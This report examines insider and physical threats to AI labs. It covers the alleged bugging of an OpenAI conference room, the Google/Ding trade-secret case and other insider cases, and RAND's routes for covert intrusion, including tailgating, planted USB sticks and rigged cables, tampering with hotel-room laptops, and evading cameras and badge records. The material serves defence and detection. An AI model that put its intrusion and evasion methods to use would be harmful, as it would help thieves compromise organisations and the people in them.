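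Prosecutors in the same federal district have brought the heavier charges before. A grand jury there indicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding on four counts of trade secret theft, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*). An FBI agent's sworn complaint accused Ahmad Abouammo, the Twitter employee bribed by Saudi Arabia, and two other men of acting as agents of a foreign government (Wu, 2019). Alfozan faces only the first charge in the table. Besides prison, a conviction could bring a fine of $250,000 and three years of supervised release, according to Business Today (*Spy device in OpenAI office?*).

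Officials' statements went well beyond the complaint. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, called the case an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications" and a serious threat to national security. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited it to argue that winning the race to superintelligence was a national security matter. The complaint does not allege that anyone sent Alfozan, or state what he meant to do with any recordings. Prosecutors can add charges if they find more evidence, but the officials' remarks are not evidence that they will.

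### The dispute over bail

In October, the court considered whether Alfozan would flee. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia". They also alleged in the complaint that he, his wife and another relative had booked one-way tickets there. Pernik answered that the trip was booked in advance and that his client had long-standing ties to the community and was not a flight risk.

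The defence offered Alfozan's assets and support from the Saudi consulate as security, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026). Magistrate judge Alex Tse refused to release him on 19 October. Tse was concerned that the Saudi government had offered to pay a "possibly limitless" amount, KQED reports. The Saudi government had also bought one-way tickets for Alfozan's wife and child, according to Focal News.

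A bond discourages a defendant from fleeing because he, or people he cares about, would lose money. That threat is weak if a foreign government is paying. Governments often help citizens who get into trouble abroad, so the offer to pay Alfozan's bond is poor evidence that he worked for Saudi Arabia, but it was a good reason to doubt that the bond would keep him in California.

By mid-November the defence had a stronger argument. Prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence of spying, trade secret theft or work for a foreign government, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Rizk used the admission in a new motion for release. Prosecutors complained in reply that he seemed to presume "without support" that their investigation was complete, according to CNBC reporting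 relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

They also described new evidence. Investigators had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Prosecutors said many of these involved "what may be trade secrets". According to Engadget, they alleged that he had uploaded some to Dropbox, transcribed them with AI software, and sorted the transcripts by date and subject. His phone allegedly held pictures of a "strategic partnership" document marked confidential.

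The same filing described frequent contact between Alfozan and people linked to the Saudi government. Focal News reports that he discussed the kingdom's AI projects over WhatsApp with a member of the royal family, who told him in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", apparently to agree. These contacts support the prosecutors' argument that he might leave, but they are much weaker evidence of spying. Someone with a role at a Riyadh investment firm would have ordinary reasons for them, and nobody asks for OpenAI's secrets in the reported messages.

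At the hearing on 24 November, the prosecutor Nick Parker said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. He also said they had "certainly" found evidence of trade-secret material on his computer. This need not contradict the previous week's statement, because an engineer can have secret material on a computer for legitimate reasons, and theft depends on how he got it and what he meant to do with it. The same reasoning would not apply to recordings of executive meetings that he had no right to attend.

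Tse was not persuaded that Alfozan should stay in jail. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. He was describing the case before him and did not rule out spying. Vince Chhabria, a district judge, had already questioned whether Alfozan should remain in custody without evidence for a more serious charge.

Tse set bond at $1 million. Alfozan had to pay half himself, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, which dealt with the problem of Saudi money. He must wear an ankle monitor, keep to a curfew and stay in northern California. He may not contact OpenAI employees or look at company information beyond what the court allows for his defence, according to Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026). After the hearing, Rizk predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory".

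Prosecutors asked the court the next day to send Alfozan back to jail, again citing his ties to Saudi Arabia. His lawyer says he has followed every condition of his release and isn't a flight risk. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, but press reports from that day do not give the outcome. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay.

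### No files on the device, hundreds on the computer

OpenAI recovered no files from the memory card in the device behind the television, according to the complaint. The card may still have held files. The Justice Department said that the device's contents were encrypted, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device*, and an investigator without the key might be unable to recover any files from even a full card. The device may also have failed or never started recording.

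Most of the audio on Alfozan's computer probably didn't come from the device behind the television, so it doesn't settle the matter. The recordings of OpenAI meetings are from throughout September, but the chatbot prompts about building a recorder began on 24 September, and OpenAI dated the installation to about 28 September. Anything from the first three weeks must have come from an earlier device or from something simpler, such as a phone or a laptop. If OpenAI's date is right, the device behind the television could have recorded for about two days before the security team found it.

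The device behind the television may therefore have come late in a month of recording. OpenAI would have to work out what people said in many meetings, perhaps in several rooms, and could not do so from the device alone. When the company made its reassuring statement in October, prosecutors had not yet described any of these files in court.

The same gap in dates could help the defence. If "dozens" means fewer than 100, more than 400 of the 540 files may have nothing to do with OpenAI. Some of the others may be recordings of meetings that Alfozan attended, where the rule on consent could protect him. To use a recording as proof that the hidden device worked, prosecutors would need to link it to the device, for example through the date, the room or the sound. Without that link, the recordings might still help show his intent, which could be enough because the law covers attempts.

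### Which controls failed and which worked

If the prosecutors' account is right, several of OpenAI's controls did little to stop Alfozan but helped to identify him afterwards.

#### Room booking

Only executives and their assistants could book the conference room, and Alfozan had no authority to enter it. He allegedly went in anyway, at least on 5 October and presumably when he installed the device. Restricting who can book a room doesn't stop other people from entering it. That takes a lock that checks each person's badge, and press accounts of the complaint mention no such lock on this door.

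The rule was more useful as evidence. An executive's assistant could have had an innocent reason to look behind the television, such as a loose cable, but Alfozan would find it harder to explain even being in the room.

#### Camera cover

OpenAI had cameras near the room but none inside it, so nobody has footage of the device being installed. The cameras outside filmed Alfozan nearby almost a dozen times in September. Because he worked there, a guard watching live would have had little reason to stop him, though the sightings look suspicious now. Reports do not suggest that anyone noticed a pattern before the security team found the device.

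The camera installed afterwards produced some of the strongest evidence in the case, partly because OpenAI kept the discovery quiet enough for someone to come back and check. But nine days passed between the discovery and the arrest, and for at least part of that time a man with a second recorder was still moving around the offices. Public accounts do not show when OpenAI first suspected him, so it is hard to judge whether the company took a deliberate risk.

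A permanent camera in every executive room would itself be a security risk, because it could film whiteboards and screens. A camera that records no sound and covers only the door would reveal less, and would still have recorded who went in.

#### Internal search tools

Alfozan allegedly used the productivity tool to help find out where the company's leaders met. Each question probably looked innocent, since a new employee or someone planning a workshop might ask the same thing. If the security team investigated every such query, it would waste most of its time.

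Limiting the tool's answers would be easier. An engineer needs to know which rooms he can book, but rarely needs to know where executives meet outside partners. The warning from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues about AI assistants that reveal too much applies here, even though a calendar entry is far less valuable than a training recipe. The tool's records later helped investigators, who by then had a suspect.

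#### The inspection

OpenAI's security team found the device quickly, about two days after its installation. Public accounts do not explain why the team looked behind the television. OpenAI can expect to catch similar devices again if a routine technical sweep found this one, but the company was lucky if somebody just happened to notice something odd.

The September recordings make the inspection look less impressive. If Alfozan was recording meetings for weeks, earlier inspections either missed his equipment or did not happen. Some of it may also have been impossible to find by inspection, since a security team searching an empty room at night won't find a phone that its owner has taken home.

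The bag was a separate success that owed a lot to carelessness, because whoever left it had put a recorder in with Alfozan's wallet and identification. OpenAI shouldn't assume that the next suspect will make the same mistake.

#### Forensic work with AI

OpenAI says it used its own models to understand the device and where it came from, and that this identified the employee who planted it. The company has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how much the models contributed. It also sells those models, so it has a commercial reason to give them credit.

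OpenAI's description of the device as "sophisticated" deserves similar caution, because according to the complaint, the same model of hardware sold on Amazon for $24. The device could still have been sophisticated, since software can do a lot with cheap hardware. But the price suggests that someone would not need a state's resources to attempt this, and RAND already ranks a lone insider well below a state agency on its scale.

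The match between the device and the chatbot prompts seems more important than any general claim about AI. Reports do not name the chatbot. If it was OpenAI's own, the company could have searched its own records, which few other employers could do. If it belonged to a competitor, investigators would probably have needed that company's help. Either way, the method works only if a suspect asks a chatbot for advice from an account that can be traced to his household, and someone who already knew how to build a recorder would have left no prompts.

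#### Monitoring of copied files

OpenAI may have had no chance to detect the alleged Dropbox uploads. If Alfozan moved audio from his own recorder to his own computer and then to his own account, none of it would have needed to cross the company's network. The files would also have been small. At the 32 kilobits a second used earlier for recorded speech, eight hours of talk on every working day in September would come to about 2.4 gigabytes, roughly a thousandth the size of the 2.1-terabyte model. To prevent this kind of loss, a lab has to keep recorders out of the room, including the phones that almost everyone carries.

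## How have other insiders taken secrets, and what gave them away?

The OpenAI recording case has yet to go to trial, so the fullest public record of an insider at an AI developer is still from the case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose job offer from Beijing was mentioned earlier. Two other Silicon Valley cases involve methods that Ding's does not. In one, the accused allegedly photographed computer screens, and in the other, a foreign government paid for the information it wanted.

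### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. The job gave him access to designs for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and for the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its reliance on Nvidia.

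The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates his uploads from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied material from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google had a system that logged certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors said copying the material this way helped him avoid immediate detection.

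Prosecutors' count of the files grew from more than 500 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) to more than 1,000 a year later. The final figure was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. At 3,000 characters a page, that would be about 42 megabytes of plain text, 1/50,000 the size of the 2.1-terabyte model described earlier.

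As far as the indictment shows, Google noticed nothing until December 2023, seven months after those uploads ended. On 2 December, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google detected it. Six days later, he told a Google investigator that he had wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files or his links to the Chinese companies Rongshu, which had told investors that he was its chief technology officer, and Zhisuan, a start-up he had founded.

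Google left his network access in place for another three weeks. In that time, he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. He also downloaded files from his cloud account to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

On 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

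Some of the evidence had therefore been in Google's records for 19 months. If Google had searched the same history on 8 December, it would probably have found the uploads before Ding moved the files to his own computer.

#### The borrowed badge

Google's door records were also misleading. On 29 December, investigators reviewed camera footage and saw another employee scan Ding's badge at the entrance on 4, 6 and 8 December, when he was in China. The last scan was on the day Ding signed his statement. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be working at the office. Prosecutors described the colleague as an intern, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

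Google had an automatic check that might have caught this. It alerted the security team if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while the employee's account connected from an internet address somewhere else. The trick was risky on any day when Ding logged in from China, but it isn't clear from the indictment whether the alert went off. The check compares a badge with an account, so it doesn't identify who is holding the badge. The cameras recorded who was at the door, but Google seems to have reviewed the footage only once Ding was a suspect.

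### Stealing for a company or for a state

The jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria, who later questioned Alfozan's detention, threw out the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place.

Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, and both require a trade secret. The law defines this as information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Those measures include physical security, and the indictment lists Google's guards, cameras, badge-controlled doors and visitor escorts. Careless security could therefore weaken a prosecution as well as make the theft easier. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, but the jury disagreed.

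Besides the intended benefit and harm listed in the earlier table of offences, prosecutors in an ordinary theft case must show that the accused knowingly took, copied or received the secret without authority, and that the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.

Economic espionage requires the same kind of taking as trade secret theft, but prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that it would benefit a foreign state, instead of proving economic benefit and harm to the owner. The beneficiary can also be a foreign "instrumentality", such as a company that the government controls. The government need not have asked for the secret or paid for it. An engineer who steals for his own start-up can commit economic espionage if he knows that the theft will help a foreign state.

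The espionage case against Ding failed because the charges covered copying between June 2022 and April 2023, but the best evidence that he wanted to help China came later. In November 2023, he circulated a presentation citing Chinese national policy on AI, and in December he prepared an application to a talent programme saying that his product would help China match international computing power. Chhabria said at a hearing that it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

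Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies from the start. They also pointed to the files he downloaded in December 2023, when the evidence of his intent was stronger. But Chhabria said they had never told the jury that this download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

In an earlier case, a federal appeals court in 2024 considered the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer who took turbine designs from his American employer. According to the Federal Reporter's summary of the decision, Zheng set up two businesses in China, sent the secrets to his partner, asked Chinese local governments for funding and explained how the ventures fitted national policy. The court found this sufficient to prove that he intended to benefit a foreign government or instrumentality. Zheng was charged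 with conspiracy, an agreement to commit the crime, so his case is not exactly comparable to Ding's.

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. According to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, prosecutors had asked for 70 months, the defence for three months of home confinement and the probation office for no more than six months. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, though Mint reports the fine as $25,000.

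At the sentencing, Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen". In August he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He may have meant that Ding copied the files methodically but had little idea how to use them.

The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing against his own conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

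In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The department can impose sanctions without a jury finding on anyone's intent. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. The indictment says that Ding signed over 7 percent of the company to a MiraclePlus affiliate in exchange for capital, but it does not say whether the money arrived. China's commerce ministry says the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen secrets.

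Google's loss is much the same whether Ding meant to help himself or Beijing. The difference matters more to Ding, because each espionage count carries a longer maximum prison term than a theft count and a fine of up to $5 million, rather than $250,000. Under the current rulings, his case should not be counted as state espionage.

### Photographs of screens

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* reports the arrests of Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali on 19 February 2026. The sisters had worked at Google, and Khosravi at another technology company. Prosecutors accuse all three of stealing secrets about processor security, cryptography and other technologies. The announcement was published on the day of the arrests, before the defence had responded, and the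 defendants are presumed innocent.

According to the indictment, Samaneh Ghandali moved hundreds of Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform, each named after one of the defendants. Google's security systems detected her activity in August 2023, and the company revoked her access. She then allegedly signed a statement that she had not shared confidential information with anyone outside Google. Over the following months, she and Khosravi allegedly searched for ways to delete messages and photographed hundreds of screens showing information from Google and his employer.

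The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 pictures of Khosravi's work screen with her phone. Prosecutors say a device linked to her opened the pictures while she was in Iran.

Most file monitoring misses photographs of a screen because no file leaves the company's system. Khosravi's employer might have had a record that he opened the documents, but doing so was presumably part of his job. To catch or prevent the photography, the company would have needed a camera in the room, an alert colleague or a ban on phones, and none of these would help if an employee took a laptop home and photographed the screen there.

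Photography is slow. At ten seconds a page, it would take almost 39 hours to photograph the 14,000 pages that Ding copied, and model weights would take hundreds of millions of pictures. But a few photographs could be enough to capture a training recipe or a chip diagram.

The arrests came two and a half years after Google detected the transfers. The announcement doesn't explain the delay. Investigators may have needed the time to search accounts and build a case, but a lab cannot count on an arrest to stop a leak quickly. Revoking Ghandali's access stopped her from copying anything more from Google's network, but it didn't protect the files already on her personal devices or the information on another company's screens.

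Prosecutors charged conspiracy, trade secret theft and obstruction, but not economic espionage, even though they say confidential material went to Iran. Opening a file in a country is much weaker evidence of economic espionage than giving the file to that country's government.

### The Saudi agents at Twitter

In the Twitter case, the Saudi government was directly involved, and it wanted information about people rather than technology. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, prosecutors charged two Twitter employees, Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, along with a third man, Ahmed Almutairi. The employees allegedly used their access to look up private information about users, including dissidents and critics of the government, and passed it to Saudi officials, who therefore did not need to hack Twitter.

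In a 2019 complaint, the FBI accused Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, of looking up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about him late in 2015. Twitter confronted him that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day, before anyone could arrest him. If the newspaper's account is right, Twitter learned of the threat from outside, after months of searches that its own systems could have recorded.

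Abouammo did stand trial, and in August 2022 a jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as a foreign agent, money laundering and falsifying records. It acquitted him on five counts of wire fraud. The court sentenced him to 42 months in prison, as Mint reported. He continued to appeal. The Justice Department lists a resentencing hearing for June 2025, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) shows the case before that court in January 2026.

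Prosecutors could show that Abouammo had a relationship with the Saudi government, so they did not need the Economic Espionage Act. A Saudi official had paid him, and he gave the FBI false documents about the payments. Nothing comparable came out in the public account of Ding's trial.

AI labs have a similar weakness because people tell chatbots about their politics, health and relationships. A government hunting for dissidents might find those conversations more useful than a training recipe. Security designed to protect only weights and research would leave the conversations exposed.

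### Disputes over departing staff

Many allegations about departing employees go to civil court. A company can bring the case itself, without waiting for the FBI, and has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. It can also ask the court to stop a former employee from using its files. But much of the evidence in these cases comes from companies with an interest in slowing down a rival.

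The October 2026 Wall Street Journal article in Mint reported no court finding that anyone had stolen files in either the dispute between Apple and OpenAI or xAI's lawsuit against its former engineer.

A civil lawsuit can lead to a criminal case. The self-driving car company Waymo sued Uber in 2017 over files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken from Google, and the judge referred the matter to prosecutors. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count and was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the judge called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021.

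### What the known cases leave out

The three main cases have a few things in common:

| | Ding | Ghandali and Khosravi (accused) | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they took, or allegedly took | Designs for AI chips and data-centre software | Files on processor security and cryptography | Private data about users |
| Route | Uploads to personal cloud accounts | Messaging channels, personal devices, photographs of screens | Lookups by employees, passed to Saudi officials |
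| What raised the alarm | An alert about later uploads, then news of his pitch in Beijing | Google's internal security systems | A warning from Western intelligence, according to the New York Times |
| How long it took | 19 months from the first upload to its discovery | 30 months from detection to arrest | Months of lookups in 2015; charges in 2019 |
| Outcome | Theft convictions and a year in prison less a day; both sides appealing | Arrests in February 2026 | Abouammo convicted, 42 months; Alzabarah left the country |

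In each case, an employee had, or allegedly had, a valid login, so locks and guards at the entrance would have done little to help. Google accepted a signed denial from Ding and, allegedly, one from Samaneh Ghandali. A false denial can help prosecutors later, but it does not recover any files. Checking everything a suspect has copied is more useful, and labs can design their monitoring programmes to do it.

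These cases cannot show how common insider theft is. A theft becomes public in this way only if the company notices it, somebody reports it and prosecutors think they can prove it. Nobody knows what proportion of thefts get that far. Three known cases would imply about six thefts if half did, but about 300 if only one in 100 did.

The known cases probably also make thieves look more careless than they are. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree", advertising Google's technology to investors. Google discovered the full extent of his copying only after it learned of one of those pitches. An engineer who took the same files to a competitor without advertising them might never have attracted attention.

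The known cases also depend on whom investigators choose to suspect. Under the China Initiative, a programme from the first Trump administration, prosecutors brought a series of mostly unsuccessful cases against US academics of Chinese origin. The Biden administration ended it in 2022 but said it would pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways. If investigators look harder at people with ties to China or Iran, they will find more thieves among them, whether or not such people steal more often. Insiders also take secrets to American competitors, as Levandowski did.

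The known cases are also skewed toward methods that leave digital records. Investigators can search upload logs years later, whereas a photograph or a remembered idea may leave nothing on the company's systems. Even the alleged photography by Ghandali and Khosravi emerged in a case that began with file transfers. An employee who used only a phone camera would be much harder to catch.

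## How do covert intruders get in, and how are they and their devices found?

Unlike an insider such as Ding, an outsider has no badge or login, so he must first get into the building or reach a device that has been taken out of it. He usually needs to leave unnoticed too, because a lab that discovers a break-in can change its encryption keys, search the rooms and call the police. It helps him that an office has to let in hundreds of people every morning, along with visitors, parcels and cleaners.

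### RAND's physical routes

In its 2024 report, RAND describes seven ways to get unauthorised physical access to a system, with a view on who could use most of them:

| Route | Who could use it, in RAND's judgement | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to servers or other devices | Often possible where security is unexceptional; capable groups can hire local criminals | Attackers posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank |
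| Planting portable devices | Fairly easy | A USB device from a car park on a base in the Middle East infected the US Defense Department in 2008 |
| Reaching devices kept elsewhere | Opportunistic thieves; for hotel rooms, states and other capable groups | The suspected copying of a US commerce secretary's laptop in 2007 |
| Defeating cameras, alarms and digital locks | No particular group; researchers and activists have both done it | Activists got into hundreds of thousands of security cameras made by Verkada |
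| Breaking into protected hardware | Probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale | RAND lists techniques, not thefts |
| Armed break-in | Trained, well-equipped people, at much greater cost and risk | Robbers incapacitated a guard at a Chicago data centre and took servers |
| Military takeover | States and exceptionally large criminal organisations | Soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup |

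RAND's ratings are expert judgements. Of its 38 techniques, physical and otherwise, only eight seemed feasible for a leading state agency but out of reach for every attacker below OC4. A criminal gang or a determined individual could therefore also use most of the techniques a spy might try.

Physical crime carries a higher risk of arrest than hacking, and often a heavier sentence. RAND thinks this deters capable attackers less than one might expect, because they can hire local criminals anonymously. If the police arrest a burglar hired this way, the burglar may not know who ordered the theft.

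It is hard to say how often any of this happens. Almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches involved some physical element, but that figure covers all kinds of organisations, and RAND warns that the source may define "physical" differently.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add two routes that matter more for research secrets: reading over someone's shoulder, and removing equipment or storage from the premises. As an example of removal, they cite a shipyard contractor who stole almost $600,000 worth of computer equipment from the US Navy. He resold it, apparently for the money, but a buyer could have wanted the data on the drives.

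### Following someone through the door

On 15 April 2026, a man got into Anthropic's lobby by walking closely behind an employee who had swiped a badge. The badge was valid, so the door opened, but a simple badge reader can't count how many people walk through. The employee either didn't notice the man or didn't stop him. Few people like to shut a door on a stranger, because it feels impolite.

A guard made up for the failure at the door by rushing to stop the man, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Anthropic says it tells its security team to calm such situations down and not to detain people. This is sensible with someone who seems distressed, but a suspected thief could also walk away, and the lab might have only camera footage to identify him.

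The man was probably not a spy, since he drew attention to himself by volunteering his warning to a guard. The report mentions no recording equipment and no attempt to reach the offices. A thief would more likely have tried to look like an employee arriving for work, and we can't tell from this incident whether the guard would have noticed one.

Labs can ask staff to challenge people they don't recognise, although this gets harder as a company grows and nobody knows everyone. A vestibule that admits one person at a time doesn't depend on staff being willing to confront strangers.

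A borrowed badge, like Ding's, creates a similar problem, because the badge reader identifies only the card. Biometric checks, such as fingerprint scans, tie the entry to a person. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce them only at ISL4, their second-highest level for protecting insights, and only for high-risk zones.

### Cleaners, contractors and false pretexts

Some intruders persuade people to let them in. They may pose as an employee who has left something in a room, a client with an appointment or a technician with a repair to do. In the London case, at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, the false cleaners were trying to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The Australian agents who bugged East Timor's cabinet room posed as aid workers renovating government offices, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Renovation was a particularly good pretext because builders have a reason to carry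 tools and open up walls.

An intruder can get in through a job that has nothing to do with computers. RAND points out that any service is enough if it takes someone into a room with a sensitive device or document. A lab may vet its engineers for months but let a cleaning company, whose staff change every few weeks, go anywhere in the building at night.

A genuine contractor may also be working for someone else. States capable of OC4 or OC5 operations can set up supply or consulting companies as fronts, so checking that a visitor's employer exists is not enough. The lab is better protected if it confirms the visit with the person who supposedly arranged it, using contact details it already has, and sends an escort who understands the job well enough to tell a repair from sabotage.

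RAND's SL2 measures include restricting and logging visitors to data centres. An office that does the same at least has a list of names to check if someone later finds a strange device.

### Deliveries and stray cables

Someone can get a device into a building without going inside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount a 2015 allegation that the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to Syria's state telecoms company, added malicious software and sent it on. The access reportedly extended into the country's mobile network. In another case, people who had attended a scientific conference in Houston received CDs by post containing both the proceedings and malware.

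These methods differ greatly in difficulty. Anyone can mail a disc, but the experts judged it much harder for amateurs and lone professionals to tamper with hardware in the supply chain, because they lack the necessary access or relationships with manufacturers.

Leaving a device where an employee will find it is easier still. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, said that people regularly plug in USB sticks they find in car parks, often to work out who owns them. Security staff have warned about this for years. Nevo was more worried about charging cables with hidden electronics, which sell for about $180 and can give an attacker remote control of a computer. He was sure that a technology company's employees would use such a cable if they found it on a shelf of spares, but he had seen no reports of anyone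 using one in a real attack.

Warnings alone are a weak defence because few people are suspicious of a cable. RAND considers it more reliable to configure computers to refuse to communicate with unapproved devices, or at least to report them. A lab can also hand out its own cables and throw away any of unknown origin, which is much cheaper than investigating a breach.

### Laptops outside the office

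Office security does little to protect a laptop left in a hotel room. Hotels need master keys, and their staff have good reasons to enter rooms. The locks may also be poor. Researchers at the security company F-Secure found a flaw in one widely used system that let them copy master keys. After a researcher showed how to open hotel locks made by Onity, the company refused for months to pay for the replacement parts the locks needed.

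RAND says that capable groups, including states, have arranged access to devices in hotel rooms. They can also break into an employee's home or enter it under a pretext, for instance by posing as a plumber or a guest. Full-disk encryption protects a stolen laptop fairly well, especially if it was switched off. It gives less protection to a laptop that the owner gets back, because an intruder may have altered it to capture the password the next time the owner types it.

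When a laptop goes missing, the owner notices and reports it, and the company can cut off its access within minutes. If someone tampers with a laptop and leaves it where it was, the owner will probably take it back to the lab and connect it to the network. Labs therefore have good reason to inspect laptops after risky trips.

### How long a hidden device can last

In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden plaque of the Great Seal of the United States. It contained a listening device, which US intelligence did not discover until 1952. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the device was passive and transmitted only when someone outside directed radio energy at it, so at other times a search team's receiver had nothing to pick up.

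The plaque avoided most of the difficulties of a break-in because the Americans themselves brought it inside. As a gift bearing their national emblem, it looked like it belonged there. For about seven years, the device could pick up nearby conversations, however often the embassy changed its locks and codes.

Malware that arrives on physical media can be similarly persistent. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET of 17 malware families that used USB devices to reach isolated networks. Many had operated for years before anyone detected them.

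OpenAI, by contrast, estimates that it found the device behind its television about two days after it was installed. Both devices are on record because someone found them, and undiscovered devices could have been running for longer than either. It would therefore be wrong to treat seven years as typical or two days as the modern standard.

Unlike the Moscow device, a recorder that only stores sound has to be retrieved, so whoever planted it must come back or send someone else. That gives the lab a second chance to catch them, which is why a security team may prefer to watch a device for a while before removing it. Screening people as they leave a secure area, an ISL4 measure, could also find the recorder.

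### Cameras and badge records

If cameras cover every way into and out of a sensitive area, a lab will know who went in, when, and how long they stayed, even without a camera inside.

The cameras need protection too. The activists who broke into Verkada's system could watch live feeds and search old footage. RAND notes that an intruder with such access could learn where the blind spots are, or switch the cameras off during a break-in, although nobody did so in that case. In 2017, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held patrol details, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen. Similar information about a lab would be valuable to a burglar.

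Badge records are more useful when a lab compares them with computer logins. If someone logs in to an account from a desk inside the building, but the account owner's badge has not opened a door that day, the owner may have followed a colleague in, someone else may be using the account, or the badge system may have missed a scan. Google's automatic check looked for a badge used in one place and a login from another.

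Most mismatches will be innocent. If 2 percent of 1,000 employees follow a colleague through the door each morning, the comparison produces 20 alerts a day, and guards will soon stop reading them. A lab can cut the number by enforcing its rules on tailgating, or by checking only the rooms that matter most. The comparison won't catch an employee who uses his own badge and login, or a visitor who never touches a computer.

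### How avoiding surveillance leaves a trace

An intruder who tries to avoid leaving records may create other evidence. The false scans of Ding's badge while he was in China were far more damaging to him than an unexplained absence would have been, because they were evidence of an attempt to deceive Google.

Gaps in camera and badge records can be just as informative. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to walk between two cameras in a corridor, and someone takes 20 minutes. A guard then knows to search the stretch between the cameras, even though neither filmed what happened there. A badge record that shows an entry to a secure area but no exit suggests that the badge's owner followed someone out, used another exit or is still inside.

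Disabling a camera has the same drawback, because the recording stops at a known time. Cameras also fail for ordinary reasons, so a single fault is weak evidence of an intrusion. But a fault at two in the morning, a minute before a nearby door opens, is suspicious enough to send a guard.

All of this depends on records that an intruder can't alter without being noticed. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware protection of the monitoring logs and a system that looks for anomalies in them. Someone also has to review the records while there is still time to act on them.

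### Tamper seals

A tamper seal is a label, tag or fastening that is visibly damaged if somebody opens the item it seals. Labs can put seals on server cabinets, computer cases and the covers of conference-room equipment. The next inspector can see from a damaged seal that someone has been inside, but seals do not keep anyone out.

Seals therefore work only if someone inspects them. If a technician checks a numbered seal every Friday and finds it broken, the lab has a week of footage and badge records to examine. After a year without checks, it would have to search a year of records, and it may not have kept them all. The inspector also needs a list of each seal's number and location, because an intruder might replace a broken seal with a new one.

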